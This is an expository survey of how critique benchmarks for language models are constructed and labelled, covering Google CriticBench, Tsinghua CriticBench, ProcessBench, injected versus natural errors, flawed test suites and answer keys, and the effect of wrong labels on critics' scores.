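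The two scores for Joseph's spending look swapped. With 64 samples, the most lopsided split that still has a second answer is 63 to 1, which gives a certainty score of 5.98, so a certainty score of 7.86 is impossible. Exchanging the two numbers solves the problem, because the base-2 logarithm of 7.86 is 2.97. A split of 55 correct answers to 7 copies of one wrong answer would produce both values.

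Swapped or not, the Joseph item is too easy for the GSM8K range, and the HumanEval and TruthfulQA examples are too easy for theirs, so none of the three belongs in the final benchmark. The most likely explanation is that the researchers took them from an earlier stage of the selection, but they present them as examples from the benchmark, and an outsider can't check this explanation without the released data. A reader who judges the difficulty of Google CriticBench by these three items will underestimate it.

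The scores for the razors question also make it less surprising that the model caught its own mistake. A correctness rate of 0.93 means that PaLM-2-L gave the correct answer, 25 cents, almost as often as its most common wrong answer, so 25 cents was one of its two most frequent answers.

### One family of generators or several

All the responses in Google CriticBench come from PaLM 2. Luo and colleagues say they avoided models from OpenAI and Meta because those companies attach conditions to the use of their models' outputs, and the team wanted to publish a benchmark with as few restrictions as possible. A critic's score therefore depends on how well it detects the mistakes of one family of models, and the PaLM 2 critics in the study were judging responses from their own family.

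This could bias a comparison between critics for or against a PaLM 2 critic. Such a critic may share the misconceptions behind the errors, which would lower its score. But it may also find the style of the responses easier to follow. PaLM-2-L did better than the other pretrained critics in 2023, but that may just be because it was the strongest model.

Luo and colleagues tested critics of each size on responses from generators of each size. They found that large models were generally good at criticising responses from small ones, whose errors tend to be more obvious. The same critic would therefore score higher on a benchmark made with weaker generators.

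Lin and colleagues used eight models to generate responses for the Tsinghua CriticBench: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of LLaMA 2 and three sizes of Vicuna. These are more varied than PaLM 2 alone, but they are not all independent, because Vicuna is a LLaMA model with further training. Each model answered each question by *greedy decoding*, always choosing the most probable next word, which gives a single, typical response. Lin and colleagues then removed responses without valid reasoning and drew at random from the rest.

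Greedy decoding may have found many convincing wrong answers even without a search for them. When a model's most probable response is wrong, the error is usually one the model makes often. Greedy decoding would rarely produce a random error that appears in one sample out of 64. However, the method gives no control over the balance of labels or how hard the wrong responses are to recognise.

Zheng and colleagues generated the solutions in ProcessBench with twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, but only the GSM8K part uses all twelve. The MATH part uses ten because a programming bug left out two of the largest models. For the two olympiad-level parts, the researchers dropped the less accurate models and kept eight, only two of which are Llama models. Qwen models generated about 69 percent of the solutions across the whole benchmark.

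| | Google CriticBench | Tsinghua CriticBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 4 in the final set | 8 | 12 for GSM8K, 10 for MATH, 8 for the olympiad-level parts |
| Families | PaLM 2 | GPT, LLaMA 2, Vicuna | Qwen, Llama |
| How the models answered | Random sampling, 64 or 100 responses per query | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
| How the builders chose | One convincing wrong and one correct response per query and generator, then queries near the balance point | At random, after removing responses without valid reasoning | Equal numbers with right and wrong final answers |
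| Share of correct responses | 50% | 48% | 35% |

The share is low in ProcessBench because Zheng and colleagues balanced the solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and many solutions with correct final answers contained faulty steps.

When a benchmark uses many generators, the identity of the generator can be a strong hint about the label unless the builder balances the labels for each one. In the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, wrote 37 faulty solutions and 4 correct ones, while Qwen2.5-72B, a large one, wrote 2 faulty solutions and 21 correct ones. A critic given only the name of the model that wrote each solution could always guess that model's more common label and be right on 274 of the 400 items, or 68.5 percent (again the present author's own calculation). Always guessing "faulty" would be right on 207.

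Critics aren't told which model generated a response, but small and large models write differently, so a critic could judge by clumsy phrasing instead of checking the mathematics. ProcessBench partly prevents this, because a critic gets credit for a faulty solution only if it names the first wrong step, which the style doesn't reveal. The pairs in Google CriticBench prevent it entirely. An ideal design would combine many generators with a matched pair of responses from each, one correct and one incorrect. However, strong models rarely fail on easy problems and weak models rarely succeed on hard ones, so many of the pairs would not exist.

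### Natural and injected errors

The errors in all three of these benchmarks are *natural*, meaning that a generator made them while trying to answer. A builder can instead create *injected* errors by putting them into correct responses. The builder then knows exactly where each error is and what kind it is, without paying an expert to look for it. The builder can also make rare kinds of error as frequent as common ones, and use the original response as a control that is identical except for the error. Teams that test code critics have inserted bugs for such reasons.

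Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or lack support, by where the errors come from. They use three classes:

- *Natural* benchmarks collect what models write in the ordinary course of a task, and people or programs find the errors afterwards. This is closest to real use, but the builder has little control over which errors occur, and they vary from model to model.
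- *Semi-natural* benchmarks also contain errors that a model really made, but the builder arranges the conditions so that errors become more likely. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the text that a model would need to answer the question. HaluEval-Wild picks real user queries that are likely to cause trouble.
- *Synthetic* benchmarks contain errors that the builder creates directly. HADES alters existing text, and FAVA-Bench inserts false facts of chosen types. These give good coverage, but the errors may carry traces of the method that produced them.

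Under this scheme, ProcessBench and the Tsinghua CriticBench are natural, while "semi-natural" fits Google CriticBench better. PaLM 2 made every error in Google CriticBench unaided, but Luo and colleagues kept only queries on which the model's answers vary and only its most frequent mistakes, a selection similar to HaluEval-Wild's. The mix of items is therefore very different from what a PaLM 2 user would have met. Belikova and Rykov warn that a semi-natural benchmark over-represents the failures that its conditions bring out.

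#### Training critics on injected errors

How different injected errors are from natural ones is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from experiments that train on one kind and test on the other. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, studied responses to questions about tables in which the model misquotes a value or leaves out a row. They trained two critics from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One learned from errors that another Qwen model had really made. The other learned from injected errors of four types:

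- exchanging a value the response uses for one in another row;
- exchanging it for one in another column;
- deleting the row that contains it from the table;
- deleting a row from a list in the response.

The test set had 3,600 pieces of real responses, half of which contained an error, from three generators and three sets of questions. The critic trained on natural errors beat the untrained model in all nine combinations. Its overall F1 score, which balances catching errors against raising false alarms, was 78.2, up from the untrained model's 69.5. The critic trained on injected errors improved mainly where the test shared a generator or a set of questions with its training data. It did worse than the untrained model on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, and on responses by Llama4-Scout, a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had learned quirks of the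 injected errors.

One of their examples shows what such quirks might be. A table of medals gave the Soviet Union's gold medals as 7, with asterisks around the number. The generator misread this as the number of silver medals, wrote that the marked 7 presumably meant 7, and concluded that the Soviet Union had won the most silver. The correct answer was Sweden, with 4. The odd formatting caused the mistake, and the response included a justification for it. An editing rule that swaps columns could produce the same wrong number, but it would pick the cell without regard to what might confuse a reader, and the response would contain no justification. Deleting a row from the table produces an even less natural mistake, because the response then quotes a value that appears nowhere in the table.

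The comparison is not entirely fair to the critic trained on injected errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labeled the natural training data and also labeled the test set, using the reference answers. The critic trained on natural errors may therefore have gained an advantage just by learning to judge as Sonnet does. Three annotators checked 100 of Sonnet's test labels and found about 93 percent of them correct, which limits how large this advantage could be. The advantage also probably would not explain why the critic trained on injected errors scored below the untrained model.

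#### The same error in a different place

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports that making the injected errors more realistic was not enough. The researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles step by step. To teach the models to notice their own errors, they replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones in a fifth of the training examples, and followed each wrong step with an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

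To make the errors realistic, the researchers studied how models go wrong in multiplication, then wrote an injector that omits a carry, changes a digit, or adds a small random number, with suitable frequencies. To test the injector's coverage, they took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors for the same step as each one. In more than 95 percent of cases, at least one injected error matched the natural one exactly.

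The trained models still failed to generalise from injected errors to natural ones. Wu and colleagues gave each model a partial solution that ended just after an error and checked whether the model's next step flagged it. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model flagged 94 percent of injected errors but only 8 percent of natural ones. On multiplication, the gemma-3 model flagged 83 percent of injected errors and 20 percent of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, flagging 100 percent and 78 percent, but the share of errors it corrected dropped from 99 percent for injected errors to 40 percent for natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step.

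Since the injector produced nearly all the same wrong numbers, the difference must lie in where they appear. The injector omits a carry at a randomly chosen step, where the model would usually have got the sum right and so assigns the wrong result a low probability. A natural error appears where a model of the same kind found the wrong result to be the most probable output, so it still seems likely when the model checks the step. This is my interpretation, but it is consistent with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that errors depend on their context and that covering the right types is not enough.

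These were very small models on toy tasks. They were also correcting work in progress, while a critic judges a finished response that may come from a different model. The drop should be smaller when the critic and generator have different weaknesses. But the result applies directly to self-critique. A model that finds errors planted in its work may miss many of its own, so a benchmark of injected errors would overestimate its ability to critique itself.

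Wu and colleagues also briefly tried having a language model write the errors. The model often announced that it was making a mistake, or made one that no one would make by accident. An announced mistake would ruin a benchmark item, because the response would contain its own label. The researchers think careful prompting might help, although tuning the prompts to produce the right errors at the right frequencies amounts to writing an injector by hand.

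#### Keeping the two kinds apart

Natural errors also have limits, because they represent only the models that made them. Current models make different mistakes from those PaLM 2 made in 2023, so a critic that catches all of PaLM 2's errors may still miss those of a newer generator. Injected errors don't solve this problem, but they can cover a type of error that current generators make too rarely to collect.

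*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both injected and natural errors. It covers optimisation, where a model turns a description of a business problem into equations and then into code that a solver can run. The benchmark has three separate sets. The first uses 484 items that experts have confirmed to be correct to measure false alarms. The second uses 1,266 items with injected errors of known types to measure whether a critic can say exactly what is wrong and where. The third uses 6,292 items that language models wrote and experts labelled to measure detection of natural errors.

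Injected errors are best for testing whether a critic can locate an error, because their labels are beyond dispute, while natural errors are needed to estimate how often a critic will miss errors in practice. Li and colleagues report that their own system, which divides the checking among several specialised critics, beat a single critic on all three sets. The injected and natural errors therefore favoured the same system in that comparison. When the two kinds of error give different results, as they did in the experiments on tables and multiplication, separate scores show a difference that a single average would hide.

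## Labelling whole responses as correct or incorrect

Whoever injects an error into a response knows where it is, so the label is already known. When errors occur naturally, the benchmark's builder has to find out which responses are wrong. The easiest method is an *outcome label*, a single label for the whole response that depends only on its final answer or on how its code behaves in tests. The 780,000 responses behind Google CriticBench were too many for a team to read by hand, but a program could label them all. The program doesn't check the reasoning, however, so a response that reaches the right answer by faulty steps is still labelled "correct".

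Wrong labels penalize critics for correct judgments. The benchmark records a false alarm when a critic finds a bug in a program labelled "correct", and a missed error when a critic accepts a bug-free program labelled "incorrect".

### Three automatic rules

For GSM8K, Luo and colleagues extracted the final number from each response and compared its value with the reference answer using SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. But this comparison ignores units. The razors query asks for a price in cents, so a response that reasoned correctly in dollars and ended with 0.25 would be labelled "incorrect". Luo and colleagues instruct critics to check that the unit fits the question and to reject any answer that isn't a single number, so critics judge responses by roughly the standard used to label them.

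For HumanEval, a program is labelled correct if it passes every unit test. A unit test runs the function on one chosen input and checks the output. Luo and colleagues ran the tests in an isolated environment with a limited number of Python modules, so a sound program that imported some other module would presumably fail.

For TruthfulQA, the response is correct if the option it picks is the one marked in the answer key.

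Each rule compares the response with a reference answer, a set of tests or a marked option, all written earlier by other people. Any mistakes in that material carry over to the label, and the comparison can add more.

### Adding GPT-4 and human reviewers

Lin and colleagues labeled the Tsinghua CriticBench in three stages. A program first matched each response against the reference answer or ran the tests. GPT-4 then judged each response separately, with instructions to look for bad reasoning behind a right answer and for answers that were nearly right. A person decided the cases where GPT-4 and the program disagreed. Lin and colleagues print three of these disagreements, and GPT-4 was right in all three.

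| Source of the query | What the response did | Label by rule | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Calculated 120 minutes and answered "C) 120", although option C is 36 minutes | Correct | Incorrect |
| HumanEval | Was meant to keep words whose length is a prime number, but recognised only 2, 3, 5 and 7 | Correct | Incorrect |
| HotpotQA | Answered "Polk County" where the key has "polk" | Incorrect | Correct |

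In the AQuA case, the rule checked only the answer letter, which happened to be right. In the HumanEval case, the program would wrongly drop 11-letter words such as "mathematics", but none of the tests contains one. In the HotpotQA case, the text comparison was too literal.

The reviewers also found questions whose options don't include the right answer. In one question from the Date dataset, Jane and John married on January 2, 1958, and today is their fifth anniversary. The date must be January 2, 1963, but that isn't among the six options, and the answer key marks January 2, 1961 as correct. Lin and colleagues found that every question about this wedding in the dataset had faulty options.

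People review only the labels on which the rules and GPT-4 disagree, which saves work but means that nobody catches a mistake they both make. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a critic, and any mistake it shared with the rules would have counted in its favour. This probably mattered little in early 2024, when GPT-4 reached an F1 of 86 and the next best critic reached 64, but it would matter more in a close comparison.

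### Programs that pass weak tests

HumanEval has few tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted 9.6 on average, with a median of 7 and a minimum of 1. They give the example of a function that should return the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a Python type that doesn't preserve order. The elements came out in order anyway on HumanEval's short inputs, so the program passed.

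To catch such programs, Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, which averages 764 tests per problem. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution with some of the existing tests and asked it for difficult inputs. A program then made many variants of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discarded variants that the function was never meant to handle. They ran each generated program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

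The usual score on HumanEval is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves within k attempts. Liu and colleagues tested 26 models and found that pass@k was lower on the new tests, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3 to 28.9 percent depending on k. The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had been no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

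Those are the largest drops, and they come from different generators, so they don't give the share of wrong labels in either CriticBench. They do show that a program labeled "correct" because it passed HumanEval's own tests can easily be wrong. Luo and colleagues print what seems to be an example, a response labeled "correct" to the problem about numbers that are closer together than a threshold. The response checks whether the distance between two numbers is less than *or equal to* the threshold. Given the numbers 1.0 and 2.0 and a threshold of 1.0, it returns "true", although the numbers are exactly 1.0 apart. Because of the label, a critic that pointed out this error would have lost a point.

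Adding more tests does not help when the reference solution is wrong. HumanEval+ treats the reference solution's outputs as correct, but Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. In those cases, the extra inputs add more wrong expected outputs, and correct programs fail.

#### Checking the tests before using them

Some bad test suites can be detected without reading any programs. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well eight models judge code, using CoderEval, a set of 460 programming problems with tests. They first checked whether each reference solution passed its tests, and then whether a function that did nothing useful could also pass them.

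| Reason for removing a problem | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution failed the tests | 20 | 39 |
| An empty function passed | 9 | 0 |
| A function that only returned a fixed value, such as 0 or nothing, passed | 17 | 1 |
| **Problems left, out of 230** | **184** | **190** |

The three checks removed 86 problems, or 19 percent of the set. Any builder who labels code with tests could run them with almost no extra work, but they catch only the most obvious faults. A test suite can reject a function that always returns 0 and still accept one that treats 7 as the largest prime. Even the best judge on the cleaned set, GPT-4-turbo, accepted about half of the wrong implementations.

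### Tests that reject good programs

The opposite fault is common in tests that developers wrote for a particular program. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem's description and changes the code. The tests come mostly from the developers' own fix. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts checked each problem and rejected many others for unfair tests.

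The experts missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

- 35.5 percent had tests that demand details of implementation which the description never mentions. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that uses a different name crashes before the tests begin.
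- 18.8 percent had tests for extra behaviour. In one, the developers had fixed three faults at once and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.
- 5.1 percent had other flaws.

The auditors picked problems on which a strong model had failed, so the share of flawed problems in their sample can't be applied to the whole set. They found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16 percent of the 500. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362.

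Unfair tests can also favour models that remember details of the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally good program from a generator that did not remember the parameter would fail. In a critique benchmark, the two programs would have opposite labels, and a critic could not find the reason in the query or the code.

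OpenAI then recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after also auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the set's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Software agents that could run the tests and inspect the code reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the set. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent. Agents seem to notice more easily when a test rejects a good program than when it would accept a bad one, perhaps because they can look at the failed attempts.

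SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro test models that write code rather than critique it, and their tasks leave more room for hidden requirements than HumanEval's short functions do. A single bad test can still mislabel responses in a critique benchmark. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives an example from MBPP, which supplies 300 items to the Tsinghua CriticBench. The function should check for empty dictionaries, but one test expects "true" for a list even though its first entry contains 1 and 2. A wrong program also passes the tests for this problem, so they can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones.

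An incorrect test would be especially harmful here because Luo and colleagues prefer incorrect programs that pass most of the tests. If one test out of ten is wrong, a correct program fails that test and passes the other nine, so it is labelled incorrect and ranked among the most convincing wrong answers.

### Wrong answer keys in mathematics

Luo and colleagues mention wrong reference answers as one reason models might fail a query every time, but they don't estimate how many GSM8K contains. In a benchmark built from pairs, each wrong reference answer can distort the results more than one might expect.

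Suppose the right answer to a query is 12 but the key has 10, and a generator answers 12 in 45 of 100 samples and 10 in 30. The selection program would treat 12 as the most common wrong answer. It would choose a response that ends in 12, label it "incorrect", and pair it with a response that ends in 10, labelled "correct". Both labels would be wrong. The same could happen with each of the three generators in the GSM8K part, so one mistake in the key could produce six mislabelled items, and a critic that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong on all six.

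The difficulty filter gives some protection against errors in the answer key. In this example the correctness rate is 30 ÷ 45, or 0.67, which is within the range that Luo and colleagues kept for GSM8K. If the generator had answered 12 in 90 samples and 10 in only two, the rate would have been 0.02, and the filter would have removed the query. The filter therefore removes queries with a wrong key when almost all the samples differ from the key, and keeps them when the samples are divided. Queries with two reasonable readings are a particular problem because models may split between the two answers. The rate is then close to 1, the same as for an ideal query of moderate difficulty.

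In multiple-choice mathematics, a response can give the correct letter despite a wrong calculation, as in the yo-yo question from AQuA. A builder can avoid labelling such a response correct by checking both its letter and its calculated value against the reference answer.

### Ambiguous and guessable options

In question answering, the answer key may be wrong, or the question may have no definite correct answer. Examples of the second problem are "Who are you?" and the question about the closest planet in Luo and colleagues' prompt for generators. The prompt accepts Venus, so a response that argued well for Mercury would get the label "incorrect", even though a fair-minded critic would probably accept the response.

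No one seems to have measured how many TruthfulQA labels are wrong for this reason. The nearest evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, where Balepur and colleagues found that some questions have more than one correct answer because a model wrote options that were meant to be wrong but are correct.

Multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. Balepur and colleagues describe a question with the options "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can". A model given only the options can pick the soda can because it is the odd one out. It might also infer that the other three are hard to dispose of and that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some of the knowledge the question was meant to test. To separate these cases, Balepur and colleagues had three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If the answer was right but the guessed question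 was wrong, they counted the item as having a shortcut. GPT-5, their best judge of whether the guessed question matched the original, agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time.

TruthfulQA seems open to this kind of guessing, because its wrong options are often popular misconceptions and a model can just pick the most sceptical option. Luo and colleagues' prompt also favours sceptical options, because it counts answers that are true only within a belief system or tradition as incorrect. When a generator guesses well, the label is right about the option but doesn't show whether the analysis before it is sound. A critic can also judge the option by how sceptical it is, without reading the analysis.

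### What wrong labels do to a score

Let *a* be a critic's true accuracy, the share of responses it judges correctly, and let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so the critic can match the label in two ways. It can judge correctly where the label is right, or judge wrongly where the label is wrong. If the critic's mistakes are independent of the label errors, the first happens with probability a(1 − e) and the second with probability (1 − a)e. The measured accuracy is therefore

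m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a critic is right 90 percent of the time, 5 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, the critic's measured accuracy will be about 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, four points below its true accuracy.

The loss is e(2a − 1), so it grows with the critic's ability. A perfect critic scores 95 percent on the same benchmark. A critic that guesses at random scores 50 percent whatever the error rate, so wrong labels can't explain the poor results on HumanEval in 2023, when the strongest critic without instruction training scored 54 percent. True accuracy is a = (m − e) ÷ (1 − 2e), and even if a tenth of the labels had been wrong, that critic's true accuracy would have been only about 55 percent. Wrong labels matter much more for strong critics. In the table-reading experiments by Yang and colleagues, about 7 percent of the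 sampled test labels were wrong, so a perfect critic would score about 93 percent, and small differences near that level mean little.

Under this formula, wrong labels also shrink the differences between critics' scores to 1 − 2e times their true size, but the critics' ranking stays the same. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, a true difference of five points is measured as 4.5 points.

#### When the errors are not independent

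Everything so far assumes, with little reason, that the critic is as accurate on mislabeled items as on the others. A bug subtle enough to get past a test suite is likely to get past the critic too, and a misleadingly worded question can fool both the critic and the person who wrote the answer key.

Let *b* be the critic's accuracy on the mislabeled items alone. The measured accuracy is then

m = a + e(1 − 2b)

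If b equals a, this is the first formula again. On a benchmark with 5 percent wrong labels, a critic with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 95 percent if it shares every mistake in the labels (b = 0) and 85 percent if it is right on every mislabeled item (b = 1). Two equally accurate critics can therefore score ten points apart, with the higher score going to the one that shares the labels' mistakes, so the benchmark can rank critics in the wrong order.

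This is why it is a concern when one model both checks the labels and is tested as a critic. The same concern applies to a critic trained on data labelled by the same rule as the benchmark, since it may have learned the rule's mistakes.

### Why hard items gather wrong labels

Benchmark builders often remove easy items, which usually raises the share of wrong labels among those that remain. When every strong critic disagrees with a response's label, the response may be very hard to judge or the label may be wrong, and the critics' scores don't show which.

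Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on images. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, each with a label for the object it shows. Guo took the more recent of two separate relabellings as the truth, by which 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong, and selected the images that classifiers failed to label as expected. One classifier failed on about a quarter of the images, and 28 percent of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images, and 61 percent of those had a wrong label. Only 11 percent of the 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone looking for hard images would want.

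The arithmetic behind this applies to any benchmark. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, f the share of all items that survive the selection, and c the share of mislabeled items that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = πc ÷ f

If 2 percent of the labels in a pool are wrong, and a selection keeps 10 percent of all items but 40 percent of the mislabeled ones, the share of wrong labels rises to 8 percent (0.02 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1). Guo's strictest selection kept about a fifth of the mislabeled images but less than 2 percent of the correctly labeled ones.

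Results on images don't carry over directly to critique benchmarks. Guo's classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, so a correct classifier is almost certain to disagree with a wrong label, and many photographs show several objects. The high rate in OpenAI's first audit suggests a similar pattern for code, since o3, a strong model, kept failing those 138 problems. But OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved, so there is no rate to compare it with. Google CriticBench is most exposed to wrong labels in its HumanEval part, which keeps problems that the generators almost never solved.

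Guo's study also has encouraging results. ImageNet-A, a well-known set of hard images, was built by collecting images that a classifier got wrong and then having people pick out the clear pictures of single objects. When one annotator relabeled a small sample without seeing the original labels, about 10 percent of the original labels were wrong (the interval runs from 5 to 16 percent), which is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that human review after the selection can remove many of the label errors that the selection brings in. In ImageNet-Hard, 32 percent of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label, yet correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only one point and moved the top ten models by two places at most.

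### Auditing the labels

Guo found that selecting the images on which all the classifiers fail is about as good at finding wrong labels as a standard method that ranks images by the classifiers' confidence. A builder of a critique benchmark can use strong critics in the same way. An audit that looks only at the disputed items would miss the errors that critics and labels share, though, so it needs a second sample:

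1. Run several strong critics from different model families on the whole benchmark. Put the items where most of them disagree with the label in one group and everything else in another.
2. Draw the same number of items at random from each group, for example 100, and mix them.
3. Remove the labels and the critics' verdicts, and give every item to at least two reviewers who don't know which group it came from. For mathematics, they solve the problem before they read the response. For code, they write tests of their own from the description. For multiple-choice questions, they mark every option they could defend.
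4. Have a third person settle disagreements, with "cannot be decided" as a permitted answer.
5. Report the error rate of each group separately, with the group's size.

The reviewers should be people, at least for now. Guo had two models judge the ImageNet-A images, and the models found wrong labels in only 4 percent, missing most of the errors that the annotator had found. People make mistakes too, since the two relabelings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of the images.

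Blinding matters because reviewers who know that an item is under suspicion may look for a fault until they find one. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro took the good precaution of judging each task before seeing the automatic analysis, but every task they saw had already been flagged. If OpenAI had mixed in some of the 445 unflagged tasks, the results would show how often the engineers call a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter missed.

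In an invented example, critics dispute the labels of 400 of a benchmark's 3,000 items. Reviewers check 100 disputed items and find 40 wrong labels, then check 100 of the other items and find 2. That suggests about 160 wrong labels among the disputed items and 52 among the rest, or 7 percent overall. Averaging the two rates would give 21 percent, which is far too high because the disputed group is small. The estimate of 52 is very uncertain, because with 2 errors in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 7 percent, or about 6 to 180 items. A builder with time to spare should enlarge that sample first.

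Correcting only the disputed labels brings them into line with the critics that disagreed with them. The errors that those critics share with the labels remain. Their scores go up, partly for good reason, but a new critic still loses points for giving the right verdict where a label is wrong.

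## Marking the first wrong step

Some responses reach the right answer through a wrong step. Even a better answer key can't expose that step, so a benchmark needs *step labels*, which record where a response goes wrong. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, labels each solution with the number of its earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. The critic has to return the same number.

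In one item, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step numbering starts at 0. Step 0 gives the cosine's period as 360°, and step 1 uses it to reduce 568° to 208°. Step 2 applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get −28°. Subtracting an angle from 180° reverses the sign of its cosine, so the label is 2. Step 3 uses the true fact that −28° and 28° have the same cosine, but the correct answer is 152.

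Like the division in the razors response, step 3 is valid but uses a number produced by an earlier mistake. Zheng and colleagues argue that whether such steps count as correct is debatable, so they ask only for the first error. Because every step before the first error is correct by definition, annotators can judge that error on sound premises.

A single number also works for different kinds of critic. A language model can write an analysis and end with the number, while a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a solution, can give the number of the first step it marks as wrong. But the label doesn't record later, unrelated errors, so a critic gets no credit for finding them.

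### From solutions to labels

The generators divided their solutions into steps of different lengths. Some put a blank line after almost every sentence, and others packed several deductions into one paragraph. Naming the right paragraph out of three is much easier than out of fifteen. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between complete steps of reasoning. The model was supposed to leave the wording alone but changed it in just under 0.5 percent of cases. The researchers dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

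The doctoral-level annotators had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. Their instructions listed four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands an idea or the problem;
- completeness errors, where the solution leaves out a condition or a justification that it needs.

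The list was only a guide, and annotators did not have to record which kind of error they had found. They had the reference solutions but still had to check every step of the generated solution.

Three annotators labelled each solution. If they did not all agree, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same label. Suppose the first three answer 4, 4 and 6. If the fourth answers 4, the label is 4. If the fourth answers 6 and the fifth answers −1, no label has three votes and the team discards the solution. They discarded about 30 percent of all solutions over the whole process.

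They also discarded solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error. These made up less than 1 percent, mostly in the olympiad-level problems. The annotators had the reference answers, so they knew that a solution with a wrong final answer contained an error. They had no such warning when the final answer was right, and an error they missed there would stay in the benchmark. The overall rate of missed errors could therefore be higher than this figure suggests.

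### How often the experts agreed

| Source of the problems | Faulty solutions: first three agreed | Faulty solutions: needed five | Sound solutions: first three agreed | Sound solutions: needed five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Annotators agree less on harder problems, and much less on faulty solutions than on sound ones. The second difference arises partly because annotators who think a solution is sound can only answer −1, while those who think it is faulty can still choose different steps. The figures don't separate disagreement about whether there is an error from disagreement about where it is.

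The table also covers only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. The first three annotators agreed on about 66 percent of all 3,400. If those are 70 percent of the solutions that annotators read, the first three agreed on only about 46 percent of what they read (0.66 × 0.7). On that estimate, three mathematicians who had the reference solution disagreed more often than not about whether or where a solution first went wrong.

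Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it biases the benchmark towards cases that experts can agree on. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from especially hard problems. Faulty solutions were probably discarded more often than sound ones, since they more often needed extra annotators. A critic's score on ProcessBench therefore measures how well it finds errors that at least three out of five experts would place in the same step. The critic could do much worse on errors that divide experts, and some of those cases may have no correct label because the experts differ over how much justification a step needs.

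### Right answers with faulty steps

The main finding of ProcessBench is how often a solution with the right final answer contains a faulty step. Each part of the benchmark has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so the effect of using outcome labels instead is easy to calculate. The last column gives the accuracy, under those labels, of an imaginary critic that finds every faulty step and never raises a false alarm.

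| Source of the problems | Solutions with the right final answer | Of these, with a faulty step | Perfect critic's accuracy under outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 98.3% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 90.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 83.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 74.1% |

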